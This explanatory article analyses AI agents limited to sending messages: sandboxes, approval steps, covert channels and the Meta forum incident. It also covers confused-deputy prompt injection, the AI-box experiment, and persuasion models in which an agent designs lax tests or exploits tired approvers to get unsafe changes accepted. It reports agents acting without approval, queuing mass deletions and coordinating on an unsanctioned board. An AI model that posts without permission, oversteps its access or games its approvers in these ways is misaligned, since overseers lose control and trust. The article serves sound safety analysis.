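# Restricting an AI agent's actions while leaving its communication open

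## What does it mean to block an agent's actions but let it communicate?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or email. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent asked to fix a bug will search the code, try a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Its mistakes can affect real files and bank accounts, so a common precaution is to bar it from execution, which means changing a system directly, such as by running code, merging a change, making a payment or deleting a file. A message-only agent is barred from execution but may still write to people, and perhaps to other agents. Some message-only agents can also read files and web pages.

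### How software blocks an agent

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output such as text. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output contains a request for it in the right format. *Gmail*, a page by the AI company Anthropic on connecting its model Claude to an email account, lists tools such as `search_threads`, `create_draft` and `send_message`. If Claude's output contains a request for `send_message` with an address and some text, the software sends the email, but the same request does nothing if the software doesn't offer that tool.

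A permission is a rule about which tools an agent may use, and on what. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes allow and deny rules that a developer writes in advance, and a hook in the program that decides any case the rules don't cover. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

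Two mechanisms do most of the blocking. One is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can work without affecting anything outside. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the sandbox behind Agentic Workflows, the code-hosting company's service for running agents on a customer's code repository. The agent runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a virtual machine. A firewall limits which internet addresses it can reach, and separate containers hold the passwords and keys, so the agent never sees them. The agent can read the repository, but anything it wants to write there goes into a buffer. After the agent has finished, a set of fixed checks tests whether each update is of a kind the customer allows, such as a comment or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), whether it is within the limit, say three pull requests per run, and whether its text contains secrets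 or unwanted links. Updates that pass go on to the repository. The agent may well run code inside its container, so "no execution" here means no execution on the systems the company cares about.

The other mechanism is the approval step, in which the agent proposes an action and the software holds it until an approver consents. The approver may review one command at a time or a finished piece of work. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes permission prompts that appear before the command-line version modifies a file or runs a command. Copilot's cloud agent instead writes its changes on a separate branch of the code and cannot push to the main one. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, its pull requests always arrive as drafts and need human approval before merging.

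Suppose a company has an agent look after its software. The agent can read the code repository and message staff, but it cannot merge code, deploy it (put it on the servers that customers use) or pay anyone. One morning it finds that the billing code charges some customers twice. It messages an engineer to explain the fault and suggest a fix. The engineer merges the fix, a colleague deploys it, and someone in finance refunds the customers. These people are recipients, meaning that they read a message and may act on it with their own permissions. People made every change, but probably none of the changes would have happened that morning without the agent's message.

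### Degrees of openness

"Let it communicate" can describe many different settings, some of which differ only slightly. For example, an earlier version of Claude's Gmail connector was read-only, and Anthropic said it could not create or send emails. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the current version can draft and send emails, but by default it sends each one only after the user approves it. On business plans, the account's owners decide whether members may turn that approval off. 9to5Google called the change a huge step, since a reply can now go out without the user having seen it.

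Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, went further. Agents built on its platform could once only reply to an incoming email on the spot or write to members of the customer's own account. Gauvin and Falcão announced the end of that limit in *Cloudflare Email Service*, writing that because everyone has an email address, an agent "can interact with anyone." Cloudflare's *Configure send bindings* explains how a developer can restrict the agent to one address or a list of addresses with a line in a settings file.

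In the most closed version, the agent talks only to the person using it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a "plan mode" that works roughly this way. According to *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, asks questions and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code.

| Degree | Blocked | Open | A setting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with one user | Editing source code; running shell commands without approval | Reading, asking questions, proposing a plan | Claude Code's plan mode, in *Choose a permission mode* |
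| Drafts that a person sends | Sending before the user approves | Choosing the words and suggesting the addressee | Claude in Gmail on the default setting that Anthropic describes |
| Messages to named recipients | Email to any address off the list | Unreviewed email to everyone on it | The address list that Cloudflare offers developers |
| Messages to anyone | Only whatever other tools the developer withholds | Unreviewed email to customers, strangers and other agents | The email service that Gauvin and Falcão announced |
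| Proposals that an approver carries out | Pushing to the main branch | Writing the change and the case for it | Copilot's cloud agent, in the card from GitHub |

The rows are not in order of risk. An agent in the last row may reach only one reviewer, but what that reviewer accepts becomes part of the product, while an agent that can email anyone may have only delivery notices to send. Companies also combine the rows. The agent in the running example messages named recipients (its colleagues), and some of its messages are proposals.

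The approver does not have to be a person either. In September 2026 GitHub introduced an option, off by default, that lets its AI reviewer's approval of a pull request count towards the number a repository requires. Administrators choose which parts of the code it may approve (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A company that turns this on replaces some of the human judgement in its approval step with a second model's reading of the text the agent wrote.

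### Why build an agent this way

The simplest reason to block an agent's actions is that they happen fast and some cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check caught the commands before they ran. If Claude had only been able to recommend the deletions, a colleague would have had to read the recommendation before anything was deleted, and that delay is most of the benefit of restricting an agent to communication. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

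Their guidance describes an invented scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Blocking the agent from approving payments and editing contracts would remove the attacker's direct route, but the other agents would still trust what the procurement agent tells them.

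If every change has to go through a person, someone is also responsible for it, and GitHub has built several safeguards around this idea. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the developer who assigns Copilot a task is listed as co-author of the resulting code and cannot approve the pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that if a repository requires approvals, another reviewer must give them. Automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, also wait by default for a person to click a button.

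Recording who approved an action doesn't show that they paid attention to it, though, and the evidence suggests that people often don't. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are surely harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer at work. That less easily explains why they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

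Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default on several of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, which may matter more for message-only agents. People evidently do object when they have a proposal to think about rather than one more command to approve. The agent in the running example would mostly send proposals, so its approvers may well be more careful than one would infer from the 97% figure. However, rejecting a plan because it isn't what one wanted is easier than spotting a harmful one, and the 39% figure doesn't separate the two.

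Leaving communication open also keeps the agent useful. Much of an engineer's work is reading code and explaining what is wrong with it, which an agent can do without permission to merge. The agent can also report problems, including its own. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, a warning is added to the pull request so that a reviewer can see what the agent tried to reach. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the software goes back to asking for manual approval. Researchers have since measured some of the benefits of giving agents a channel for reporting problems.

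The engineers who build these systems treat communication as a possible source of harm. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions", such as burying a project's maintainers in pointless issues and pull requests, so it caps the number of updates and filters their text. A cap works well against flooding but does much less to stop a single message that is well written but wrong.

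### The older idea of an Oracle

Philosophers were discussing a stricter version of this design, called an Oracle AI, well before coding agents existed. An Oracle AI is a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI and rationality, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The fullest early analysis is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom.

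"Thinking Inside the Box" starts from the premise that there is no strong reason to expect artificial intelligence to stop at the human level. A system far above that level would have great power to direct the future according to its motivations, which might be flawed. Giving it the right motivations had proved considerably harder than expected, so the paper considers restricting what the system can do while leaving its motivations uncertain. It concludes that an Oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

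According to LessWrong's summary, the topics they covered include physical security (or "boxing"), the Oracle's potential for social engineering, which questions are safe to ask, and "utility indifference", a way of setting up a system's goals so that it gains nothing by steering a particular event. Social engineering bears most directly on message-only agents. It means getting a person to give access or take a step that serves the attacker, usually by deception or pressure. Boxing closes off cables and networks, but improving it does not stop the Oracle from talking the operator into something, because the Oracle must be able to send answers to be of any use. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already tried to probe this weakness with the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays the confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

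The worry about safe questions is a little different because it does not require anyone to be tricked into letting the Oracle out of its box. An operator might ask for the design of a machine and build it without being able to fully check the design. The machine would then have whatever flaws the design contained, even though the Oracle only answered a question.

The 2012 analysis may carry over only partly to a company's coding agent. It concerned a mind far beyond its operators', and some of its alarm depends on that gap, which may not exist for the agent in the running example. But this agent has a much wider channel than an Oracle, because it can write without waiting for a question and choose which colleague to write to and when. It has also read the whole repository, which perhaps none of those colleagues has done. Some of its recipients may be other agents with permissions of their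 own. It cannot merge code, deploy it or pay anyone, but it can write to people who do all three every day.

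## Is sending a message really different from acting?

Suppose the agent in the running example is wrong and the billing code charges everyone correctly. An engineer who gets its message checks the code, finds no fault and has lost ten minutes. If the agent could merge its own fix, customers might be paying the wrong amount before anyone had looked. The case for treating messages and actions differently is that a message changes nothing until a recipient acts on it, and the recipient can check it, refuse or put it off.

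The case against a real difference is that a recipient who acts on a message does so with permissions the agent lacks. "Cannot deploy code" describes only what the agent's own software will run. The agent's effect on the company depends on who reads its messages, what those people can do, and how often they do what the messages suggest. A list of the agent's own permissions may therefore greatly understate its reach.

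Both points are true, so the disagreement is about how much protection the recipient's judgement provides. An engineer who knows the billing code and has time to check the fix is a good safeguard, but one who can't tell whether it is right, or who has stopped checking, mostly just adds a delay. Computer scientists worked on related problems long before AI agents existed, and two of their ideas help show what restricting execution still allows.

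### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, because it can't detect the misuse. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, stored in a directory called SYSX. Staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so it could record statistics about its use. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output. One user entered the name of a file that held Tymshare's billing records, which was also in SYSX. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records with debugging output.

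Hardy asks who was to blame, but it is hard to blame anyone. The programmers' code for writing the output was correct until someone gave the compiler a new permission. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using. His remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, which they didn't have, instead of typing its name.

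AI agents can easily become deputies of this kind. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent can access the personnel database but the employee cannot, so if the agent answers, the employee has in effect used the agent's access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case with more steps. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment service then receives valid credentials and has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

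Hardy's remedy doesn't carry over neatly to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. David C therefore wants designers to limit what a confused model could do. One rule the article recommends, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

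If the same rule applied to people, an engineer would never do anything at the agent's suggestion that the agent couldn't do itself. There would then be little point in letting the agent write to the engineer, since its message about double charging is useful only because the engineer can merge a fix and the agent can't. A company that builds a message-only agent wants its staff to use permissions the agent lacks to act on its suggestions whenever it is right. No rule about permissions can identify when the agent is right, so somebody has to read the message and judge it. Unlike Tymshare's compiler, a person might at least wonder why anyone would want debugging notes in the billing file.

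### The confinement problem

The limits of communication are also hard to define. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passes nothing to its owner. Keeping the program from reading the customer's other files is relatively easy, but keeping it from leaking the data it legitimately receives is much harder.

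Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the program's owner can open later. Less obviously, the program might encode information in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy. It might also use a file lock, which stops one program from opening a file while another is writing to it. The confined program can signal yes or no by opening and closing a file, and any program that checks whether the file is free can read the signal. It could even vary its load on the machine so that another program can observe the slowdown. Any state that one program can write and another can read may serve as a channel, whatever its intended purpose.

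Lampson's safest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He admits that this is "quite impractical". A looser rule lets the program call others that are either trusted or also confined. Where closing every path would be too burdensome, he suggests limiting how much information can get through. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that one could close the paths through file storage and legitimate outputs, such as the bill, with little loss of efficiency. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner thought that closing the covert channels, which were never intended to carry information, would slow the system down unreasonably.

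For AI agents, this means that permission to communicate is not a simple yes-or-no setting. An agent with no email tool may still write file names, code comments and log entries that others read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Lampson's looser rule also works poorly, because a message-only agent's recipients are the people and programs that the company has not confined, some of which may be outside the company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that interactions between agents can produce failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

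However, Lampson was worried about secrets getting out, and an agent can do harm without revealing any. He mentions that a program can also injure its customer by not performing as advertised, but sets this aside because he sees no general technical solution short of certifying the program. This may well be the bigger problem for a message-only agent, since the company wants the agent's messages to arrive but can't be sure they are right.

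Lampson takes some comfort from the fact that bad output leaves the customer with evidence. That may be less true of an agent whose output is advice. OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, lists among its top ten risks for agents that "confident, polished explanations" can mislead people into approving harmful actions. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* adds that the human then performs the "final, audited action". An investigator who reads the log will find an employee taking an authorized action, and may never look for the message that prompted it.

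### How likely is it that someone complies?

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that several recipients could each perform some harmful act, and that recipient i complies with the agent's message with probability p_i. If they decide independently, the probability that they all refuse is the product of the individual probabilities of refusal. The chance that the act happens is whatever remains:

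1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If an AI agent asks one recipient to do something, and that recipient complies 1% of the time, the act has a 1% chance of happening. If it asks 200 such recipients and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the act has about an 87% chance of happening. Just 69 recipients are enough to push the chance past 50%. To keep the total risk at 1% with 200 recipients, each could comply with only about one in 20,000 messages, which seems like a demanding standard for anybody.

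The example with 200 recipients probably overstates the risk from a coding agent, since few companies have 200 people who can deploy the same software. It better fits an agent that writes to customers, because each customer can make the same mistake with a password or a payment.

Requiring more than one approver makes a harmful action less likely, because the agent needs all of them to agree. If two approvers each independently agree to a harmful proposal 10% of the time, both will agree 1% of the time. Two fairly careless people can therefore do as well as one careful person, which is much of the appeal of approval steps. But the benefit shrinks quickly when approvers are very careless. Anthropic's paid testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, and two independent approvers like that would both agree about three quarters of the time. Repeated attempts also reduce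 the benefit. If an agent can make 200 separate proposals, each with a 1% chance of getting past both approvers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

These figures all assume that recipients decide independently, but real recipients share beliefs. If everyone in an office thinks that the agent is always right about billing, they will tend to comply together or refuse together. This makes the agent less likely to find even one person who complies, but it also makes a second approver a weaker safeguard. In the extreme case where 200 colleagues always decide alike, the chance that at least one complies falls from 87% to 1%, though if one complies, all 200 do. If two approvers always decide alike, the chance that both agree rises from 1% to 10%.

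Colleagues also warn each other. If somebody alerts the whole office after ten people have read the message, the agent has had ten chances instead of 200, and at 1% each its overall chance of success is about 10%. Colleagues can also help the agent, since an employee may be more willing to follow advice that a colleague has already followed.

Errors are least independent when a company uses the same model twice, for example to write a change and then to review it. This matters more now that GitHub's AI reviewer can approve changes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two (0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones). The panel was therefore equivalent to roughly 2.18 independent judges, which is nine divided by 1 + 8 × 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent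 errors would have produced fewer than one. If the errors of the two approvers in the example above were equally correlated, both would agree to the harmful proposal about 4.5% of the time instead of 1%.

Two answers from the same model overlap even more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimation questions and measured an error correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model, against 0.591 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were worth only 1.10 independent answers. The gap between same-model and different-model overlap may be smaller when models review proposals, which is quite unlike estimating quantities. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that 52.2% of findings overlapped when the same model reviewed something twice, and 37–46% when different models did.

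A second model is therefore better than a second copy of the first, but it still falls short of an independent opinion. Using a model from another developer may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, although *Shared Item-Level Error* could not distinguish same-family models from others by the errors they shared. *Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so choosing a more accurate reviewer may not make its opinion more independent.

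### The Meta incident

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows what can happen when the recipient's judgement fails. Jyoti Mann of The Information first reported it, using internal communications and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes The Verge's report that only the engineer was meant to see the reply.

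An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this gave engineers almost two hours of access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies the employee as the person who had asked the question. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

The agent that headlines called "rogue" did not change the access settings itself. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent took no technical action beyond posting the advice. But it posted without permission, so an answer intended for one person went to a whole forum. The agent's software evidently allowed it to post, and a setting that held its replies as drafts would have given the engineer a chance to read the advice before anyone else could act on it.

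Meta replied to the story that "no user data was mishandled" and that a human could have given the same advice. Clayton added that the employee knew the advice came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply on the thread. Clayton also said that nothing would have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or done other checks. Engadget reports that a source saw no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making the data public. It also reports that, according to Meta's internal report, other unspecified issues also led to the breach.

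Clayton is right that people post bad advice on company forums, and this counts against treating the incident as wholly new. But his point is less reassuring about message-only agents, because it implies that advice alone can help cause a SEV1. The Verge pointed out that a human might have tested further before sharing the answer. A colleague also answers only a few questions a week, while an agent could answer every question on the forum, so an equally reliable agent would still cause many more incidents like this one.

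The remark about other checks matters more for the design. A message-only agent is safe to the extent that recipients check what it writes, and here an engineer at Meta who knew that the author was a bot apparently did not check enough. We can't estimate p_i from one incident, because we would need to know how often Meta's staff had received bad advice from agents and ignored it. But the incident suggests that labelling an agent's messages does not bring p_i close to zero.

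Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a human's trust. He called this a fundamentally different threat model from the one most organisations plan for. Kairinos has a safety product to sell, but Meta's published guidance partly supports him.

Less than five months before the incident, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) set out a rule against prompt injection, text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". Meta put sending a message outside the company in the same category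 as changing a system because a hijacked agent can do serious damage by emailing private data to an attacker. Meta also warned that the rule would not protect against agents' mistakes, and it counted misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious results of prompt injection. The forum post was a mistake and went to colleagues rather than outside the company, so an agent could have followed the rule and still posted it.

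Nothing in the reporting suggests that the agent was trying to persuade anybody. It answered an employee's question incorrectly, and the employee acted on the answer out of ordinary trust. A filter for manipulation would probably have let the post through, since the post contained none.

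## How much can words alone achieve in theory?

The model in the previous section took each recipient's probability of complying as given. An agent that chooses its words well might raise that probability, and theorists have used two approaches to study by how much. One is a role-playing game from 2002, which suggests that a clever talker can persuade even people who are determined to refuse. The other is a branch of economics that studies what a self-interested adviser can get a careful listener to do.

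### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment for people who thought a confined superintelligence would be harmless because they could always refuse to release it. One person plays the AI, and another, called the gatekeeper, can release it. They talk by text in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand to refuse whatever happens, and receives a small sum for holding out.

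Datawitch summarises the other rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real bribes or threaten physical harm. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so being tricked into it doesn't count. The gatekeeper can also be irrational, drop out of character or just keep saying no, which makes it hard to see how anyone could lose.

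Yudkowsky nonetheless won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. His page on the experiment lists only these two. He later played three more games in which the gatekeeper stood to lose much more money. He won the first and lost the other two, for an overall record of three wins and two losses.

Other people's results are mixed too. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* (2020) lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who won many but not all of them. Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him, and Corwin set no time limit. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported two wins by Tuxedage in 2013, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. Later that month Tuxedage played the AI twice more and lost both times.

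At least two of the later wins would have been losses if the time limits had been enforced. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, agreed to a limit of two and a half hours and got out after two hours and 32 minutes, because the gatekeeper hadn't checked the time. Datawitch gave in after about four hours, although by Datawitch's own summary a gatekeeper who lasts two hours has won. A real gatekeeper would have no time limit, so these games may still be informative, but they make the tally of wins less meaningful.

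A bigger problem is that players have kept most of the transcripts secret. Yudkowsky explained in an email of July 2002 that he didn't want readers to say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." This is a reasonable worry, since a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the gatekeeper was really persuaded or only agreed to say so, perhaps to draw attention to the dangers of AI. One reader of Datawitch's post raised this doubt. pinkgothic did publish most of a log, and an outside reviewer accepted the win but worried that the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers built the AI, may have made the gatekeeper too trusting.

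The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while the three who played for larger stakes seemed to him merely curious. Few people volunteer to play the AI unless they think they can win. Gatekeepers who win easily have little to write about, and another reader of Datawitch's post, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many such games go unreported. No gatekeeper believed the box held anything dangerous. The one who released Tuxedage no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, but reconsidering would not help much with a real AI, which only has to get out once.

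Yudkowsky described the results of his AI-box games as strictly anecdotal evidence, and that seems right. If at least one of the reported wins against a confident gatekeeper is genuine, then some people who are sure that no words could persuade them are wrong. But we can't estimate from the games how common such people are, because nobody knows how many games the gatekeeper won.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Much of what a message-only agent writes to its colleagues is cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when a well-informed sender and the receiver want somewhat different things.

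Suppose the agent in the running example has found a fault and knows how serious it is, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The engineer wants to spend an amount of effort equal to the seriousness. The agent wants the engineer to spend slightly more, by a fixed amount b, perhaps because its training rewarded it for getting bugs fixed. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the effort spent and the effort they want. The engineer knows b but not how serious the fault is.

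The agent can't credibly report an exact number. If the engineer believed every number, the agent would add b to each one. The engineer would then subtract b, and the agent would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change), the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the true number.

It isn't hard to find out how many intervals there can be. Let their endpoints be t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. An engineer who learns only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. Now take a fault exactly on the border t_i between two intervals. The agent must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would misreport some of the faults near the border. Its preferred effort, t_i + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

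t_i + b = ½ [ (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2 ]

Rearranging this shows that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length L, the lengths of all N add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total has to equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the agent has at most three credible messages. These could be called "trivial" (faults from 0 to 0.13), "moderate" (0.13 to 0.47) and "serious" (0.47 to 1). The engineer learns least about the faults that matter most, because "serious" covers more than half the scale. If b falls to 0.01, seven messages are possible. If b is 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, and it conveys nothing because the agent would send it whatever it had found. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, an online tutorial, concludes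 more generally that talk between parties with similar interests can be informative, while talk between adversaries is coarse or empty.

Three crude messages still reduce the engineer's expected squared error by about 81%, but they don't move the engineer's average effort toward what the agent wants. Effort averages 0.5 with or without the messages, because an engineer who knows the agent's bias allows for it. N is also only a maximum. There is always another equilibrium in which the engineer ignores everything the agent writes and the agent has no reason to write anything informative.

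### Bayesian persuasion

An agent can do much better if it chooses the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who picks a test and a receiver who sees both the test and its result. The sender can't distort or hide the result. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides which investigation to run and must report its outcome to a judge, but the same numbers work for code review.

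Suppose the agent proposes 100 changes to the software, of which 30 are safe. The approver knows this proportion but not which changes are safe, and accepts a change if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without more information, the approver refuses them all. The agent may now choose a test for the company's software to run on every change. The agent wants as many acceptances as possible, and the approver knows this.

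A perfect test would get only the 30 safe changes accepted. The agent does best with a laxer test that passes all 30 safe changes and 3/7 of the 70 unsafe ones, which is another 30. A change that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be safe, and the approver accepts it. The other 40 changes fail and are certainly unsafe, so the approver refuses them. The agent gets 60% of its changes accepted even though the approver knows that 70% are unsafe and that the agent chose the test to win approval.

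The approver is right about 30 of the changes it accepts and all 40 it refuses, or 70 out of 100. Refusing everything would also have been right 70 times, so the test has not improved the approver's accuracy, even though the approver reasoned correctly throughout. Meanwhile, 30 unsafe changes have gone into the product.

This is possible because Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, requires only that the approver's updated beliefs average out to the original one. Here the approver ends up giving 60% of the changes a 50% chance of being safe and the other 40% no chance, which averages to the original 30%. The agent loses no approvals by giving bad news about the 40%, since the approver would have refused those changes anyway, and it makes the good news about the rest just strong enough to win approval. In a case like this, the largest share of changes the agent can get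 accepted is the initial probability of safety divided by the probability the approver demands, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

Stricter approvers therefore get better tests. If company policy required the approver to accept only changes that were at least 90% likely to be safe, the agent could get at most about 33 of every 100 changes accepted, and only about three of those would be unsafe. The approver would be right about 97% of the time. But strictness doesn't remove the agent's influence. Robertson shows that the prosecutor in the original example still gains when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion.

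Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by whether the receiver can verify claims and whether the sender is committed to a way of reporting. Applying three of these models to the 100 changes suggests that being able to lie does not necessarily give an agent more influence.

| What the agent can do | Accepted | Unsafe and accepted | Approver's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make any claim, without evidence | 0 | 0 | 70 |
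| Prove that a change is safe, or stay silent | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Choose a test whose result the software reports | 60 | 30 | 70 |

In the first row, the agent would call every change safe, so the approver ignores what it says. The second row is what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but not lie. If the approver knows that the agent could prove a change safe when it is, the approver can infer from silence that the change is unsafe. The agent does best in the third row, where it can't lie about the result but decides what the result will mean. A company that makes its test reports tamper-proof but lets the agent write the tests may make the agent more persuasive.

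The reporting can also be imperfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a leader who can sometimes replace a central bank's report with any message they choose, without the audience knowing when. Suppose the agent could similarly change a test result to a pass some of the time. If the chance of this was at most 3/7, or about 43%, the agent could choose a stricter test and still get 60 changes accepted. Above that, a pass would no longer convince an ideal approver, and no changes would be accepted.

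### Where the assumptions fail

Both results depend on a receiver who knows what the sender wants or what the test does, and who always draws the right conclusion. Real approvers get tired. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, blocked far fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts than at the start. An approver who stops considering how the agent chose its test may treat every pass as proof of safety. The 60% limit would then no longer hold, because the agent could choose a test that everything passes and get all 100 changes accepted, leaving the approver right only 30% of the time.

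Hidden aims cause a different problem. If the engineer in the cheap-talk example wrongly believes that the agent has no bias, the agent can add 0.05 to nearly every report and get exactly the effort it wants. An engineer who wrongly suspects a large bias will ignore an honest agent's warnings. Companies can't look up a language model's bias, b, and its developer may not know it either. Experience helps to some extent, but an agent whose bad advice never comes to light would keep its influence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models out-persuaded people who were paid to persuade, but that compliance fell once the AI's unreliability was exposed.

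Even a more intelligent agent couldn't get an ideal approver to accept a 61st change, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender already chooses the best possible test. Intelligence matters when the approver can read the test's code but can't work out what the test would miss, in this case that it passes 3/7 of the unsafe changes. The theorem then no longer applies.

Some departures from the model hurt the agent instead. In the model, the sender knows how likely a change is to be safe before any test. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had all used the optimal strategy, only half of those convicted were guilty, so the true rate of guilt could be as low as 20%. Similarly, an agent that had seen an approver accept 40% of changes and assumed that all the accepted changes were safe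 would design too lax a test, and a careful approver would refuse everything.

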